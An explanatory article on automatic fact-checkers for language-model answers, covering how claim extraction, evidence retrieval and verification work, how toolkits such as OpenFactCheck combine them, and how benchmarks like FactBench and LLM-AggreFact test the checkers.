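# Comparing automatic fact-checkers of language-model answers: checking responses, scoring models and testing the checkers

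## What a fact-checker of AI answers does, and three questions asked of it

An automatic fact-checker (checker, for short) is a program that picks out the factual statements in a language model's answer, searches for evidence on each and judges each statement against that evidence. Most checkers themselves use language models. Developers use checkers to find and correct errors in single answers and to rank models by how often they get facts wrong.

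Earlier work on automated fact-checking aimed to help professional fact-checkers, who cannot keep pace with what people post online. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2024) surveyed 199 papers in *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* and note that researchers generally see these systems as support for a person's decision, not as autonomous judges of truth. A checker that grades thousands of model answers usually works without such a person, so the accuracy of its judgements matters a good deal.

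### Why long answers have no answer key

A program can check a model's answer to "Is 7411 a prime number?" by comparing its yes or no with the one right answer. This is harder when a question has many right answers. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from its own test set, "How do you play an E major chord on a guitar?" Biographies are harder still, because two good ones about the same person may share only a handful of facts, and nobody can list in advance every true sentence a model might write.

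A single mark for the whole answer would not help much either, because long answers mix truth and error. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had three commercial systems write biographies and counted, on average, between 26 and 41 separate facts in each. In ChatGPT's biographies, 40% of the sentences contained both supported and unsupported facts. Under an all-or-nothing mark, a biography with two thirds of its facts right would score zero, the same as one with a tenth right.

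Ordinary question-answering tests avoid the problem by looking only for the expected answer. They therefore credit any response that contains it, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *OpenFactCheck*, the longer of two papers on a toolkit of that name. A factuality check covers every statement in the response, including those that nobody asked for.

A rubric is the closest thing to an answer key for long answers. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had annotators list the relevant facts for about 1,500 questions on images and mark the essential ones. An automatic judge then checks a model's answer for the essential facts and for contradictions. The rubric for a photograph of a Mexican locomotive says it was introduced in 1949, and the judge flagged an answer with the dates 1939 and 1945. The same answer said the locomotive was sold to the railway in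 1964, which the rubric doesn't cover. A rubric includes only the facts its writers thought to list, and somebody has to write a new one for each question.

Checking long answers by hand takes time and money. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography. The *Factcheck-Bench* annotators needed 15 to 30 minutes to check an answer of 50 to 150 words using software made for the job. Without it, a 400-word answer took more than four hours.

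### From an answer to verdicts

A checker works without an answer key by splitting the answer into pieces small enough to look up. Chern, Chern and colleagues (2023) explain in *FacTool* that this is harder than most earlier fact-checking research because older systems typically received a ready-made claim, the evidence, or both, while a chatbot's answer comes with neither. The checker has three parts. The claim processor extracts claims, which are single statements that a reader can judge true or false without the rest of the answer. The retriever finds evidence for each claim. The verifier compares the claim with the evidence and returns a verdict.

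Claim extraction is fiddly because each claim has to make sense out of context. One answer in *Factcheck-Bench* contains the sentence that Canada is a constitutional monarchy and so "does not have a king". That sentence makes two claims, and the second is useless for a search until "it" is replaced with "Canada". Another sentence in the same answer describes Elizabeth II as queen of 15 "other" realms. Out of context, that count omits Canada, so the claim processor has to write "15 realms other than Canada" or "16 realms". This stage also removes opinions. Of the 678 statements that Wang and colleagues extracted for *Factcheck-Bench*, 16 were opinions and one was not a claim, which left 661 to check.

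To find evidence, Chern and colleagues prompt a language model to turn each claim into two queries, then collect the snippets that Google returns. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model, searches only for the name of the article's subject, so that the article's wording cannot shape the evidence. Such a search can presumably miss the one page that settles a particular detail.

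The evidence given to the verifier often covers only part of a claim. A passage that names Elon Musk as CEO of SpaceX supports only part of the claim that he is its founder, CEO and chief engineer. The *Factcheck-Bench* annotators therefore labelled each passage as supporting, partly supporting, refuting or irrelevant before they judged the claim true, false or lacking enough evidence. Many checkers have only two verdicts. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), for instance, defines the verifier's output as either "supported" or "not supported". "Not supported" then covers both claims that the evidence contradicts and claims on which the search found nothing. *LLMpedia* separates these two cases, which is useful for deciding whether to correct a claim or search again.

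A fact-checker can find the right evidence and still give the wrong verdict. One of Chern and colleagues' test claims was that the modern fortune cookie was invented in the United States. The search found a man who, by the usual account, created it in San Francisco in 1914. The verifier, which ran on ChatGPT, cited this man but judged the claim false. Across all the general-knowledge claims, this version of the checker gave the right verdict on 74%, compared with 76% for ChatGPT without search. With GPT-4, the checker reached 84%. Newer models reason better than these ones from 2023, but a checker can still go wrong in either retrieval or judgement.

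### True in the world, or supported by a document

A checker of this kind compares claims with an evidence source, which may be a given document, Wikipedia or the open web. It measures support from that source. Whether a supported claim is true depends on the source.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example in *HalluLens*. A user supplies a document that says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, and asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers "Paris", which is true but contradicts the document. A checker that works correctly should flag the answer if the document is its only evidence source, and pass it if it uses the open web.

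Ordinary mismatches between a source and the facts are common. Min and colleagues define their score relative to a chosen source, English Wikipedia in their experiments, because sources conflict and readers differ in which they trust. To see how this choice affects the results, they took 30 facts about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support and searched the whole web for them. They found support for three, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere, which Google Books lists. The sample is tiny and Wikipedia is likely to be thin on such people, so 10% is not a general rate. A checker can also pass a false claim as supported if it retrieves the wrong passage. For example, Wikipedia's text on the film *Kick* said it brought its director various debut awards, while a table showed only one.

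Models also differ in whether they do better at staying within a supplied document or at answering from memory. In Cheng and colleagues' results, OpenAI's o3 scored 36% on long answers that had to stay within a supplied document and 57% on short factual questions answered from memory, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 70% and 31%. The two tests differ in more than their source of evidence, so the gap between scores does not isolate the effect of that source. Still, a ranking of models on one test cannot replace a ranking on the other.

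### One answer, three questions

People use a checker's verdicts to find out which claims in an answer are false, how factual a model is, and how accurate the checker is. A single percentage can look like an answer to all three questions, and a toy case shows how badly that can mislead.

Suppose a user asks a model about Marie Curie, and the claim processor extracts five claims from the answer. Four are true, but the fifth, that Curie died in Paris, is false. She died in a sanatorium at Passy, in the French Alps.

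| Claim about Marie Curie | In the world | Checker's verdict | Is the verdict right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her birthplace was Warsaw | true | passes | yes |
| She named polonium after Poland | true | passes | yes |
| She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics | true | passes | yes |
| She won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry | true | flags | no |
| She died in Paris | false | passes | no |

The checker confused the Alpine Passy with the Paris district of the same name. It flagged the chemistry prize because its retriever found only a passage on the physics prize.

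The checker flags a true claim and misses the false one, so it misleads a reader who wants to know which claims are false. If an editor deleted whatever it flags, the share of true claims in the text would drop from 80% to 75%.

To score the model, we count the claims that the checker passes, which here is four of five, or 80%. The share of claims that are actually true is also 80%, so the score is exactly right even though the checker judged only three of the five claims correctly. A real score would average over a fixed set of many questions.

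The reported share differs from the true share by the number of false claims passed minus the number of true claims flagged, divided by the total number of claims. Here that is (1 − 1) ÷ 5 = 0, so the two mistakes cancel in the score, although both verdicts are still wrong.

To test the checker, we need people's own judgements of the same claims, called human labels, and we have to look at true and false claims separately. Recall on false claims is the share of false claims that the checker flags, here zero out of one. Recall on true claims is the share of true claims that it passes, here three out of four. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are actually false, here zero out of one. A checker that flags almost everything has high recall on false claims but poor precision, while one that flags only the most blatant errors tends to have low recall and high precision.

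"Precision" is also used to describe models, which can be confusing. Min and colleagues call the share of supported claims in an answer its *factual precision*. This measures the model's writing, not the checker's judgement. It also doesn't account for what the model left out, so a biography of two safe sentences can score 100%.

A checker can score a model accurately overall while misjudging many single facts, because its errors can cancel out. Human annotators put the factual precision of ChatGPT's biographies at 58.3%. When Min and colleagues automated the check, a checker that ran on ChatGPT with passages from Wikipedia gave 65.1%, and one that combined a small open model with a second method gave 58.7%. Yet the ChatGPT checker was better at picking out unsupported facts, with an F1 of 80 against 70 for the combined checker (F1 combines precision and recall into one number and is high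 only when both are). Most of the ChatGPT checker's mistakes were unsupported facts that it passed, while the combined checker made mistakes in both directions that largely cancelled out. The combined checker's estimate was less accurate on biographies from Perplexity, a system with web search, where it missed the human score by 9.9 points and the ChatGPT checker missed by 0.8.

### How each answer feeds the others

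The three questions are separate, but answering one soon requires work on the others. A model's score is made up of the checker's verdicts on its answers, so the checker's errors affect the score. Testing the checker requires model answers whose claims people have already labelled. In *OpenFactCheck*, the shorter paper on the toolkit, Iqbal, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe how the checker that does best against human labels is used to check new answers, how human verdicts on models' answers become test data for checkers, and how difficult questions from users can be added to the set on which models are scored. The Perplexity result suggests, however, that a checker that did well on one model's answers may do worse on another's.

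OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers all three questions in one paragraph. A grading model with web access looked for errors in answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT traffic. The share of claims with an error became each model's "hallucination rate", which was 26% lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o. (Bang and colleagues would call this a measure of factuality, since they reserve "hallucination" for conflict with the training data or the user's input.) People then judged the extracted claims independently and agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements, found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did, and took this as a reason to trust it. If the human labels are less reliable than the grader, as may well be the case, the 75% does not measure the grader's accuracy. A single agreement figure also cannot show whether the grader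 makes its mistakes on true claims or on false ones.

### Where the common framework came from

Each of the 2023 checkers came with its own test data. Min and colleagues used biographies of 183 people and checked them against Wikipedia; Chern and colleagues labelled 233 claims from 50 general-knowledge answers; *Factcheck-Bench* has 94 answers, most of them picked because they seemed to contain errors. Chern and colleagues' best F1 on general knowledge, 89, is for recognising true claims, while Min and colleagues' 80 is for identifying unsupported ones, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Iqbal and colleagues responded to these differences with OpenFactCheck, a single toolkit for building checkers, scoring models and testing checkers. Comparisons still need common conditions. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compared five training methods meant to make models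 more factual, using the same judge and claim verifier throughout, and found no substantial gain from any.

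## Putting different fact-checkers into one common pipeline

OpenFactCheck's first module lets a user build a checker from the parts of existing ones. This module is called ResponseEval in Iqbal and colleagues' paper and CustChecker in the longer one. The user picks a claim processor, a retriever and a verifier, and the module runs them in that order on any text, whether a model or a person wrote it. Both papers describe a version with parts from FacTool, Factcheck-GPT (the checker from the *Factcheck-Bench* project) and RARR, which Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) built to look up evidence for a model's text and then revise the text to match it.

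### Three classes and a configuration file

In the code, each part is a class, a template that fixes the part's inputs and outputs. The claim processor must return a list of claims, the retriever a list of passages for one claim, and the verifier a verdict. Developers can choose how each part produces its output. For example, one retriever might search Wikipedia with BM25, an older method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query, while another might use a paid web search service.

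The user lists the chosen parts in a configuration file and can change them without editing the program. The file also names each part's input and output, and two parts connect if the output name of the first matches the input name of the second. Matching names are a fairly weak guarantee, because they let the program find the claims but don't ensure that the claims are usable. A retriever can still be given "He is a university professor", which doesn't identify the professor.

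A success flag is passed through the pipeline and shows whether each part ran and returned the expected kind of output. If one didn't, the program issues a warning. A shared record, called FactcheckerState in the code, stores everything the parts produce. Users can also start partway through, so someone who already has a list of claims can go straight to the search. Wang and colleagues did this in their own tests so that every checker judged the same claims.

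### One answer through a mixed pipeline

The demonstration in the longer paper uses a sentence that describes the United Arab Emirates as "a federation made up of eight emirates, which were united in 1971", although the country has seven. A user could check this sentence with the combination that both papers give as their example: Factcheck-GPT's claim processor, RARR's retriever and FacTool's verifier.

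The claim processor should produce two claims. The first is that the UAE is a federation of eight emirates. The second can't begin with "which", so it becomes "The emirates of the UAE united in 1971". For each claim, the retriever writes questions, such as "How many emirates does the UAE have?", sends them to Google and returns the passages it finds.

The verifier then reads each claim with its passages. Wang and colleagues print a sample prompt instructing the language model to give its reasoning, judge the claim true or false, describe any error and correct the text. The verifier should judge the first claim false and change "eight" to "seven". The second claim is less clear because six emirates formed the federation in December 1971 and Ras al-Khaimah joined in February 1972. A lenient verifier would pass it, but a strict one might flag it.

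Components that can be connected may still be poorly matched. RARR has no claim processor and works on a whole text, but in the common pipeline its retriever receives one claim at a time. *Factcheck-Bench* describes RARR as judging a claim by comparing two answers to the same question, one from the evidence and one from the claim. Using that method with a different retriever would require supplying the question too, because a plain list of passages doesn't include it.

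The choice of verifier also determines what happens when the search finds no useful passages. The sample prompt allows only true or false and lets the model use the evidence "if needed", so the verdict then comes from the model's memory. Iqbal and colleagues' pseudocode also offers a natural language inference model, which classifies each passage as entailing the claim, contradicting it or neither. The majority label decides the verdict, and "neither" becomes "not enough evidence". If one passage refutes a claim and four are irrelevant, this verifier would return "not enough evidence", where a language model might well return "false". The pseudocode declares a true-or-false output for the verifier, which leaves no place for the third verdict, so a developer who swaps verifiers should check how the rest of the program handles that verdict.

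### How seven checkers fill the three parts

Other checkers divide the work differently. FActScore is the automated form of Min and colleagues' biography check. SAFE and VeriScore, both from 2024, check long answers against the web. *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) lets the verifier decide whether to search. To compare their own checker with several of these systems, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had to make the systems produce the same kind of output. Their account in *DeepFact* shows where the designs differ.

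| Checker | Claim processor | Retriever | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARR | None; works on the whole text | Google, with questions about the text | Compares the answers that evidence and text give to each question |
| FActScore | Splits paragraphs into sentences, then sentences into claims | Offline copy of Wikipedia | Supported or not supported |
| FacTool | Extracts claims from the whole answer at once | Google, with all queries written in advance | True or false |
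| Factcheck-GPT | Splits sentences into claims, rewrites them to stand alone, drops opinions | Google, with all queries written in advance; keeps the five best passages | True, false or not enough evidence |
| SAFE | Splits the answer into single facts | Google, one query after another, for a fixed number of searches | Supported, not supported or irrelevant |
| VeriScore | Extracts only verifiable claims, with a little surrounding text as context | Web search in a single pass | Supported, contradictory or inconclusive |
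| FIRE | None; takes ready-made claims | Google, only when the model is unsure | True or false, from the same step that writes the queries |

### Cutting an answer into claims

According to Wang and colleagues, FActScore gives a language model one sentence at a time. The model can't always tell who "he" is, so some claims are useless for a search. FacTool avoids this by giving the model the whole answer. Factcheck-GPT also supplies the whole answer as context but has the model work through it one sentence at a time, which presumably makes it less likely to skip a sentence.

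Researchers have not agreed on how much a claim should contain. *Factcheck-Bench* uses one property or fact per claim, but acknowledges that "atomic", the usual word for a claim that needs no further splitting, is subjective. Evidence for larger claims is harder to find. Xie and colleagues examined 135 claims that their checkers had misjudged and traced 30 of the errors to missing, incomplete or inaccurate evidence. Some of these claims were long, and the evidence covered only part of them. Xie and colleagues recommend limiting each claim to one to three pieces of information. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues prefer to judge whole sentences because splitting them can introduce errors.

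Factcheck-GPT's claim processor drops opinions, questions, exclamations and remarks such as "As a language model, I cannot...". Fact-checkers of public debate often drop trivial facts too, reasoning that the public wouldn't care about them. *Factcheck-Bench* assumes instead that people who ask a model a question want to know whether every fact in the answer is true. Its annotators rated only 32 of 678 claims as unimportant, which fits that assumption.

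This filtering changes any percentage calculated later. An answer with eight true facts and two opinions scores 100% if the claim processor drops the opinions, but 80% if they reach a verifier that marks them unsupported. SAFE deals with part of this problem at the end of the pipeline, through its "irrelevant" label.

### Choosing where to look

An offline copy of Wikipedia is free to search and stays the same between runs, while the web covers far more but changes over time. Wang and colleagues got better verdicts with web search in their tests, as one would expect for questions on many topics.

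A retriever that works well on one collection can fail on another. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) tested the winner of a 2025 fact-checking competition on other data. Its retriever found 73% of the relevant documents in its first five results when searching about 5,000 scientific abstracts, but only 10% in a collection of about 394,000. The claims also differed (experts wrote the first set, and the second came from social media), so collection size may not fully explain the drop. None of these claims came from language models, but a retriever in a mixed pipeline could fail in the same way. The success flag wouldn't reveal the failure, because the retriever would still return a list of passages, even if they were irrelevant.

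*UFO* (Huang, Dou and colleagues, 2024) goes further than OpenFactCheck by letting the user combine several evidence sources in a chosen order. The four available sources are evidence that people wrote for the question, reference documents, search results, and the knowledge stored in a language model.

UFO turns the model's answer into pairs of questions and answers, such as "When was X born?" and the date the model gave, rather than extracting claims in the usual sense. It also extracts keywords from the whole text, because searching with the question alone can return irrelevant results. In one case, the text was about demand for vinyl records at an Oxfam charity shop, but the question "What has led to a rise in demand for vinyl records?" brought up articles on global music trends.

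UFO then goes through the sources in order. A language model searches each passage for an answer to the question and moves to the next source only if the current one has none. It compares the answer it finds with the one in the text being checked and gives 1 for a match or 0 for a mismatch. The text's factuality score is the average over all N pairs, (s₁ + … + s_N) ÷ N, where sᵢ is the score for pair i.

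UFO stops at the first answer it finds, so a later source can't correct an earlier one. Huang, Dou and colleagues tested five combinations of sources on six datasets, with 200 questions from each and answers from six models. They resampled the questions and measured how consistently the scores separated one model from another. For texts about news, search results backed by model knowledge worked best, and the supplied documents made the results worse because they had too few details. Human-written evidence helped a lot on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On MS MARCO, a set of real search queries, it hardly mattered whether human-written answers or the pages that users had clicked came first. A developer with a similar task could probably use clicked pages instead of paying people to write answers.

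These results don't show which combination gives the most accurate verdicts, because a method can separate models consistently and still rank them wrongly. UFO's scores correlated only weakly with those of FacTool and FActScore (0.26 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement). On one set of general questions, UFO ranked the search-assisted Bing Chat second of six models, while FacTool ranked it fourth. The set-up is also partly circular, because ChatGPT ran every step of UFO and was one of the six models under test. When the other sources had no answer, UFO checked ChatGPT's responses against ChatGPT's own memory.

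### Searching once or in a loop

FacTool and Factcheck-GPT write all their queries for a claim before retrieving any results. A person would more likely try one search, read what comes up and then think of a better query. SAFE writes its queries one after another, but it runs the same number of searches for every claim, however easy.

FIRE combines searching and judging in a single step. A language model receives the claim *c* and the evidence so far, *E*, which is empty at the start. It also has its own knowledge, *k*. The step is a function with two possible results:

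f(c, E, k) = a verdict, if the model is confident; otherwise, a new search query.

If the result is a query, the program runs it on Google, adds the snippets to *E* and repeats the step. After a set number of searches, a different prompt makes the model give a verdict based on whatever evidence it has.

In the search loop, models kept writing the same query even when prompted to look for something new. Xie and colleagues therefore stopped the loop when consecutive queries or results became nearly identical, which reduced the number of searches without hurting accuracy. A prompt that encouraged more varied queries didn't help.

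FIRE often doesn't search. On one test set, GPT-4o-mini settled most claims from memory when it could write out its reasoning first. Xie and colleagues regard this as a strength, since most claims are easy and forcing one or two searches raised costs without improving the verdicts. But a FIRE verdict may then come with no evidence for a reader to inspect. Wrong knowledge in the model's memory accounted for 16 of the 135 errors that Xie and colleagues examined. Such errors are probably more common when the checker runs on the model that wrote the answer, since both would rely on the same wrong knowledge.

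### From claim verdicts to a verdict on the answer

Users often want one result for the whole answer. In Iqbal and colleagues' demonstration, the pipeline finds two claims and collects 16 pieces of evidence. It labels one claim supported and the other refuted. The web page shows an overall credibility of 50% and the judgement "False".

The credibility figure is the share of claims that the verifier supports, or what Min and colleagues call factual precision. Neither OpenFactCheck paper states the rule for labelling an answer "False". The simplest rule that fits the demonstration is that one false claim makes the whole answer false, though a rule that requires more than half of the claims to be true would also fit. The toolkit's test data are consistent with the first rule. In an answer about the head of Twitter, annotators marked five claims true and two false, and the whole answer is labelled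 "false".

A rule that labels an answer "False" if any claim is flagged gets harsher as answers get longer. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of true claims, and these mistakes are independent, an answer with 20 claims, all true, has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% chance of being labelled "False". Its credibility figure would be about 95% on average. For long answers, the percentage is more informative than the label, and the list of flagged claims is more useful still.

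Checkers with a third verdict also need a rule for handling it. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues had to combine verdicts on claims into one verdict per sentence. For Factcheck-GPT, VeriScore and FIRE, a sentence is contradictory if any claim is contradicted, inconclusive if no claim is contradicted but at least one is inconclusive, and supported only if all its claims are supported. For SAFE, a sentence fails if any claim lacks support. If SAFE finds every claim irrelevant, the sentence counts as a wrong prediction.

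The final comparison merged "contradictory" and "inconclusive" into "unsupported" so that all the systems had the same two labels. This hides the difference between a false claim and a failed search, but OpenFactCheck's shared record keeps the separate claim verdicts, so a user can still distinguish the two.

### Checkers that don't fit the three parts

A pipeline that ends with a verdict leaves out some of what existing checkers do. *Factcheck-Bench* divides the work into eight steps. The first three, which split the text, make each statement self-contained and pick out the claims worth checking, belong to the claim processor. The retriever searches for evidence, and the verifier can compare claims with evidence and decide what needs correcting. The pipeline has no place for the other two steps, editing the false claims and putting the answer back together. RARR also revises the text it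 checks. In OpenFactCheck, the only trace of such revision is the "correction" field in the sample verifier prompt.

FIRE is hard to fit in for a different reason, because its verifier must be able to request another search. OpenFactCheck, as the papers describe it, runs its parts in a fixed order and cannot return to an earlier one. A developer could put the entire loop inside the verifier class and leave the retriever out. FIRE would then run, but nobody could swap its search for another checker's without editing the code. FIRE also lacks a claim processor, which is easier to fix. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues put a claim extractor based on GPT-4.1 in front of it.

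Their own checker, DeepFact-Eval, is further still from the three-part design. It checks deep research reports, which are long reports that a language model writes after many searches, often on technical subjects. Evidence for a sentence in such a report may be scattered across a scientific paper, so a search snippet is rarely enough. DeepFact-Eval takes a sentence together with the full report and works as follows:

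1. It reads the report for the context of the sentence.
2. It writes up to five search queries that approach the sentence from different angles.
3. It retrieves documents through Google, and a cheaper model summarises them.
4. It writes follow-up questions for each document to recover details that the summary left out.
5. It decides whether the evidence is sufficient. If not, it goes back to the second step for one more round; otherwise it gives a verdict and its reasons.

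The checker keeps at most 40 sources. It doesn't need to rewrite the sentence to stand alone, because it also receives the context. OpenFactCheck's retriever template takes a single claim, so a retriever built this way would have to get the report from the shared record. A cheaper version of DeepFact-Eval judges five or ten related sentences together so that they can share evidence. This conflicts more directly with the templates, which handle one claim at a time.

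Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues found that DeepFact-Eval judged 83% of the sentences in their test reports correctly, while FIRE, the best of the four older checkers, judged 59% correctly. They attribute the gap to the older checkers relying on snippets and tending to call a sentence unsupported when the search fails. The rule for merging verdicts may also have contributed, because a sentence fails if any one of its claims is flagged, and a checker that splits a sentence into five claims has five chances to flag one by mistake.

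A developer could still wrap DeepFact-Eval as a single verifier that takes a sentence and a report and returns a verdict. Users couldn't swap its parts, but they could compare its verdicts with human labels, as with any other checker. The version of OpenFactCheck in the two papers tests only final verdicts, so a checker's inner design doesn't matter for these tests.

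## Choosing claims with known answers to test a checker on

OpenFactCheck supplies human-labeled claims for testing checkers. The claims are in FactBench, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues made by merging four older datasets. To get a checker on the leaderboard, developers download the claims, run the checker on them and upload its verdicts, running time and cost.

An unrelated benchmark, Bayat and colleagues' *FactBench* (2024), has the same name. It consists of prompts from real users and is meant to measure how often models answer wrongly. It also has some human labels, so a score "on FactBench" could refer to either benchmark. OpenFactCheck's own question set for scoring models is called FactQA and has no labels.

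### The four datasets in FactBench

FacTool-QA comes from the FacTool project and Factcheck-Bench from the Factcheck-GPT project. FELM-WK is the world-knowledge part of the benchmark presented in *FELM* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). The fourth and largest dataset consists of answers that Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) collected for *HaluEval*. The GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT wrote the answers in all four datasets, except for a few in Factcheck-Bench that GPT-4 wrote.

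| Dataset | Answers | Who labelled them | Unit | True / false / unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool-QA | 50 | FacTool's authors | Claim | 177 / 56 / 0 |
| FELM-WK | 184 | Six experts, two per answer | Sentence | 385 / 147 / 0 |
| Factcheck-Bench | 94 | Ten students and researchers, in pairs | Claim | 472 / 159 / 47 |
| HaluEval | 4,507 | Thirty hired labellers, three per answer | Whole answer | 3,692 / 815 / 0 |

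For FacTool-QA, Chern and colleagues took questions from sources such as Quora and TruthfulQA. They used ChatGPT to extract the claims with FacTool's own prompt, which limits each claim to 15 words, and then judged the claims together. The claims are therefore in the form that FacTool's later stages take as input, which may favour FacTool slightly over other checkers.

A program split the answers into sentences to make the FELM-WK items but didn't rewrite them, so an item can begin with "He" or contain several facts. The two annotators agreed on 81.5% of the sentences, the lowest rate among FELM's five subject areas, and settled the rest in discussion with a reviewer.

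Chen and colleagues also count irrelevant content as an error. If the question asks for a country where most people love playing rugby, an answer about rugby as New Zealand's national passion is labelled "irrelevant". FactBench lists 147 false items from this dataset, the same as the number of errors in FELM-WK, so it apparently labels any irrelevant sentences false. A checker that correctly passes a true but irrelevant sentence would then be marked wrong.

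The *HaluEval* answers are ChatGPT's responses to a broad mix of instructions. Li and colleagues had it answer each instruction three times and kept the 5,000 instructions whose answers differed most, because they expected more errors there. This selection probably under-represents mistakes that the model repeats every time. The labellers marked an answer as hallucinated if it contained anything false, unverifiable or irrelevant, and FactBench relabels all such answers as "false". One such answer proposed an 1840 daguerreotype as the oldest photograph of a cat, which nobody could confirm.

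HaluEval has no labels for single claims, so a checker that flags a false answer is scored as correct even if it flags the wrong sentence. Wang and colleagues left HaluEval out of their comparison of checkers and used the other three datasets.

For Factcheck-Bench, Wang and colleagues started with 45 ChatGPT failures from social media and their own brainstorming. They then added answers to questions from Dolly-15k, a collection written by Databricks employees, keeping only answers in which an automatic check supported fewer than 20% of the claims. People found false claims in fewer than half of the 55 Dolly answers in the final set, so the benchmark evidently includes many true claims that the automatic check failed to confirm. A checker of similar design will probably flag more true claims here than in a random sample of answers.

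### What Factcheck-Bench's eight steps can locate

In the Marie Curie example, one wrong verdict came from a bad search and the other from a misread place name. A test that scores only final verdicts counts two errors without showing that they need different repairs. Factcheck-Bench has human annotations for each step from the original answer to a corrected one.

| Step | What the annotators recorded | Fault it can locate |
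|---|---|---|
| 1. Split the answer | The claims in each sentence | A missing, merged or distorted claim |
| 2. Make claims stand alone | Names in place of pronouns | A search for "he" or "it" |
| 3. Pick out what to check | Fact, opinion, not a claim or other | A fact dropped as opinion, or the reverse |
| 4. Gather evidence | Five passages, and whether they were enough | A search that missed the decisive passage |
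| 5. Compare passages with the claim | Supports, partly supports, refutes or irrelevant | A misread passage |
| 6. Decide on the claim | True, false or not enough evidence | Conflicting passages weighed badly |
| 7. Correct the claim | The smallest edit that fixes it | A real error replaced with a new one |
| 8. Rebuild the answer | The full corrected text | A correction lost, or a good sentence changed |

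In the third step, ChatGPT wrongly rejected 46 of the 277 sentences that contained something to check. OpenFactCheck gives every checker the same ready-made claims, so its final score would not reflect errors like these.

The fourth step separates search failures from errors of judgement. Annotators could settle 439 of the 661 factual claims from the passages the program found. They had to search by hand for the other 222, and 21 of those remained undecided. The program's searches failed more often on false claims, with 76 of the 159 false claims (48%) needing a manual search, compared with 125 of the 472 true ones (26%). This makes sense, since few people write web pages to deny something only a chatbot has asserted. A developer whose checker misses false claims should therefore look at its search before replacing the verifier.

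A verifier can misread even a relevant passage. ChatGPT had an F1 of only about 0.1 at recognising passages that refute a claim. To repeat this test, a developer has to give the verifier the stored passages, because the labels don't apply to passages from a new search.

Sources can also conflict. For a claim that land exists on Earth, Jupiter and Mars but not on Neptune, one retrieved passage came from Wikipedia and another from a forum about a video game with a city on Neptune. Under the guidelines, annotators had to weigh the reliability of the sources as well as their number. A checker that only counts passages could give the right verdict by luck, and the labels for individual passages would help a developer notice this.

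For the last two steps, six people chose between corrected answers without knowing which model had written them. They preferred GPT-4's version 43 times and ChatGPT's 23 times, although ChatGPT's scored better on most automatic measures of similarity. Testing only the verdicts would not reveal this difference.

The annotations are biased towards the tools that helped produce them. Annotators edited claims that ChatGPT had already extracted. In the 211 sentences where the annotators and ChatGPT had the same number of claims, the wording overlapped by 88%, but some of that overlap may be because the annotators started from ChatGPT's claims.

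### When the document comes with the claim

LLM-AggreFact tests the verifier alone. It first appeared in *MiniCheck* (2024), a paper on small, cheap verifiers, and each item consists of a document, a claim and a human label of "supported" or "unsupported". It began with ten datasets and gained an eleventh, RAGTruth, later:

- summaries of news articles (AggreFact-CNN and AggreFact-XSum) and of interviews and meetings (two parts of TofuEval);
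- answers by search engines and language models to users' questions (ClaimVerify, LFQA and ExpertQA);
- model answers paired with evidence that someone retrieved afterwards (REVEAL and Factcheck-Bench);
- sentences that people wrote for Wikipedia, with the sources they cite (WiCE);
- summaries, answers and descriptions that models wrote from supplied material (RAGTruth).

Most claims are full sentences, so the verifier has to detect when a document supports only part of one. In an example from *MiniCheck*, a model summarises an interview by writing that airlines blame weather and labour problems, "but experts disagree". The sentence is unsupported because the expert disagrees only about labour and accepts that airlines can't control the weather.

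FactBench and LLM-AggreFact both include the Factcheck-Bench claims, but the correct verdict on a claim can differ between them. In FactBench, a checker should mark a true claim as true, whatever its search finds. In LLM-AggreFact, a verifier should mark the same claim unsupported if the accompanying passage is irrelevant, as about 62% of the passages collected for Factcheck-Bench are. LLM-AggreFact also labels contradicted claims "unsupported", because they were too rare to form their own class.

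A high score on LLM-AggreFact is good evidence that a verifier can accurately check claims against the documents it is given, which is what a developer needs for checking summaries. It doesn't show that a complete checker will find the right documents. The passages collected for Factcheck-Bench, for example, were enough to settle only about two thirds of the claims. LLM-AggreFact is also built on the assumption that one document is enough to support a claim, so a high score is weak evidence that a verifier can combine information from several sources.

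FactBench's claim-level scores measure search and judgement together. This is closer to real use, but a poor score doesn't reveal whether the cause is a weak verifier or a bad search. A developer building a checker for open questions would benefit from using both benchmarks.

Balanced accuracy also varies widely between LLM-AggreFact's datasets. GPT-4 averaged 75%, but scored 88% on REVEAL and 59% on ExpertQA, where guessing would give 50%. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, found that two verifiers with the same balanced accuracy on ExpertQA made opposite kinds of mistakes. GPT-4-turbo recognised 68% of supported claims and 53% of unsupported ones, while a smaller model's rates were nearly the reverse. Godbole and Jia advise users to recheck a verifier against human labels whenever they apply it to a new kind of text.

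### Picking or building a test set

The best test claims come from the model whose answers the checker will handle. FactBench's answers date from ChatGPT's early period, and some of the errors in them reflect that. One false claim in FacTool-QA is that Argentina hasn't won the World Cup since 1986, which was true until December 2022. A search easily refutes that claim, so a checker that catches such outdated claims may still miss subtler mistakes by newer models. A test set should also record when people judged each claim, because the truth of a sentence like "Jack Dorsey is the CEO of Twitter" depends on the date.

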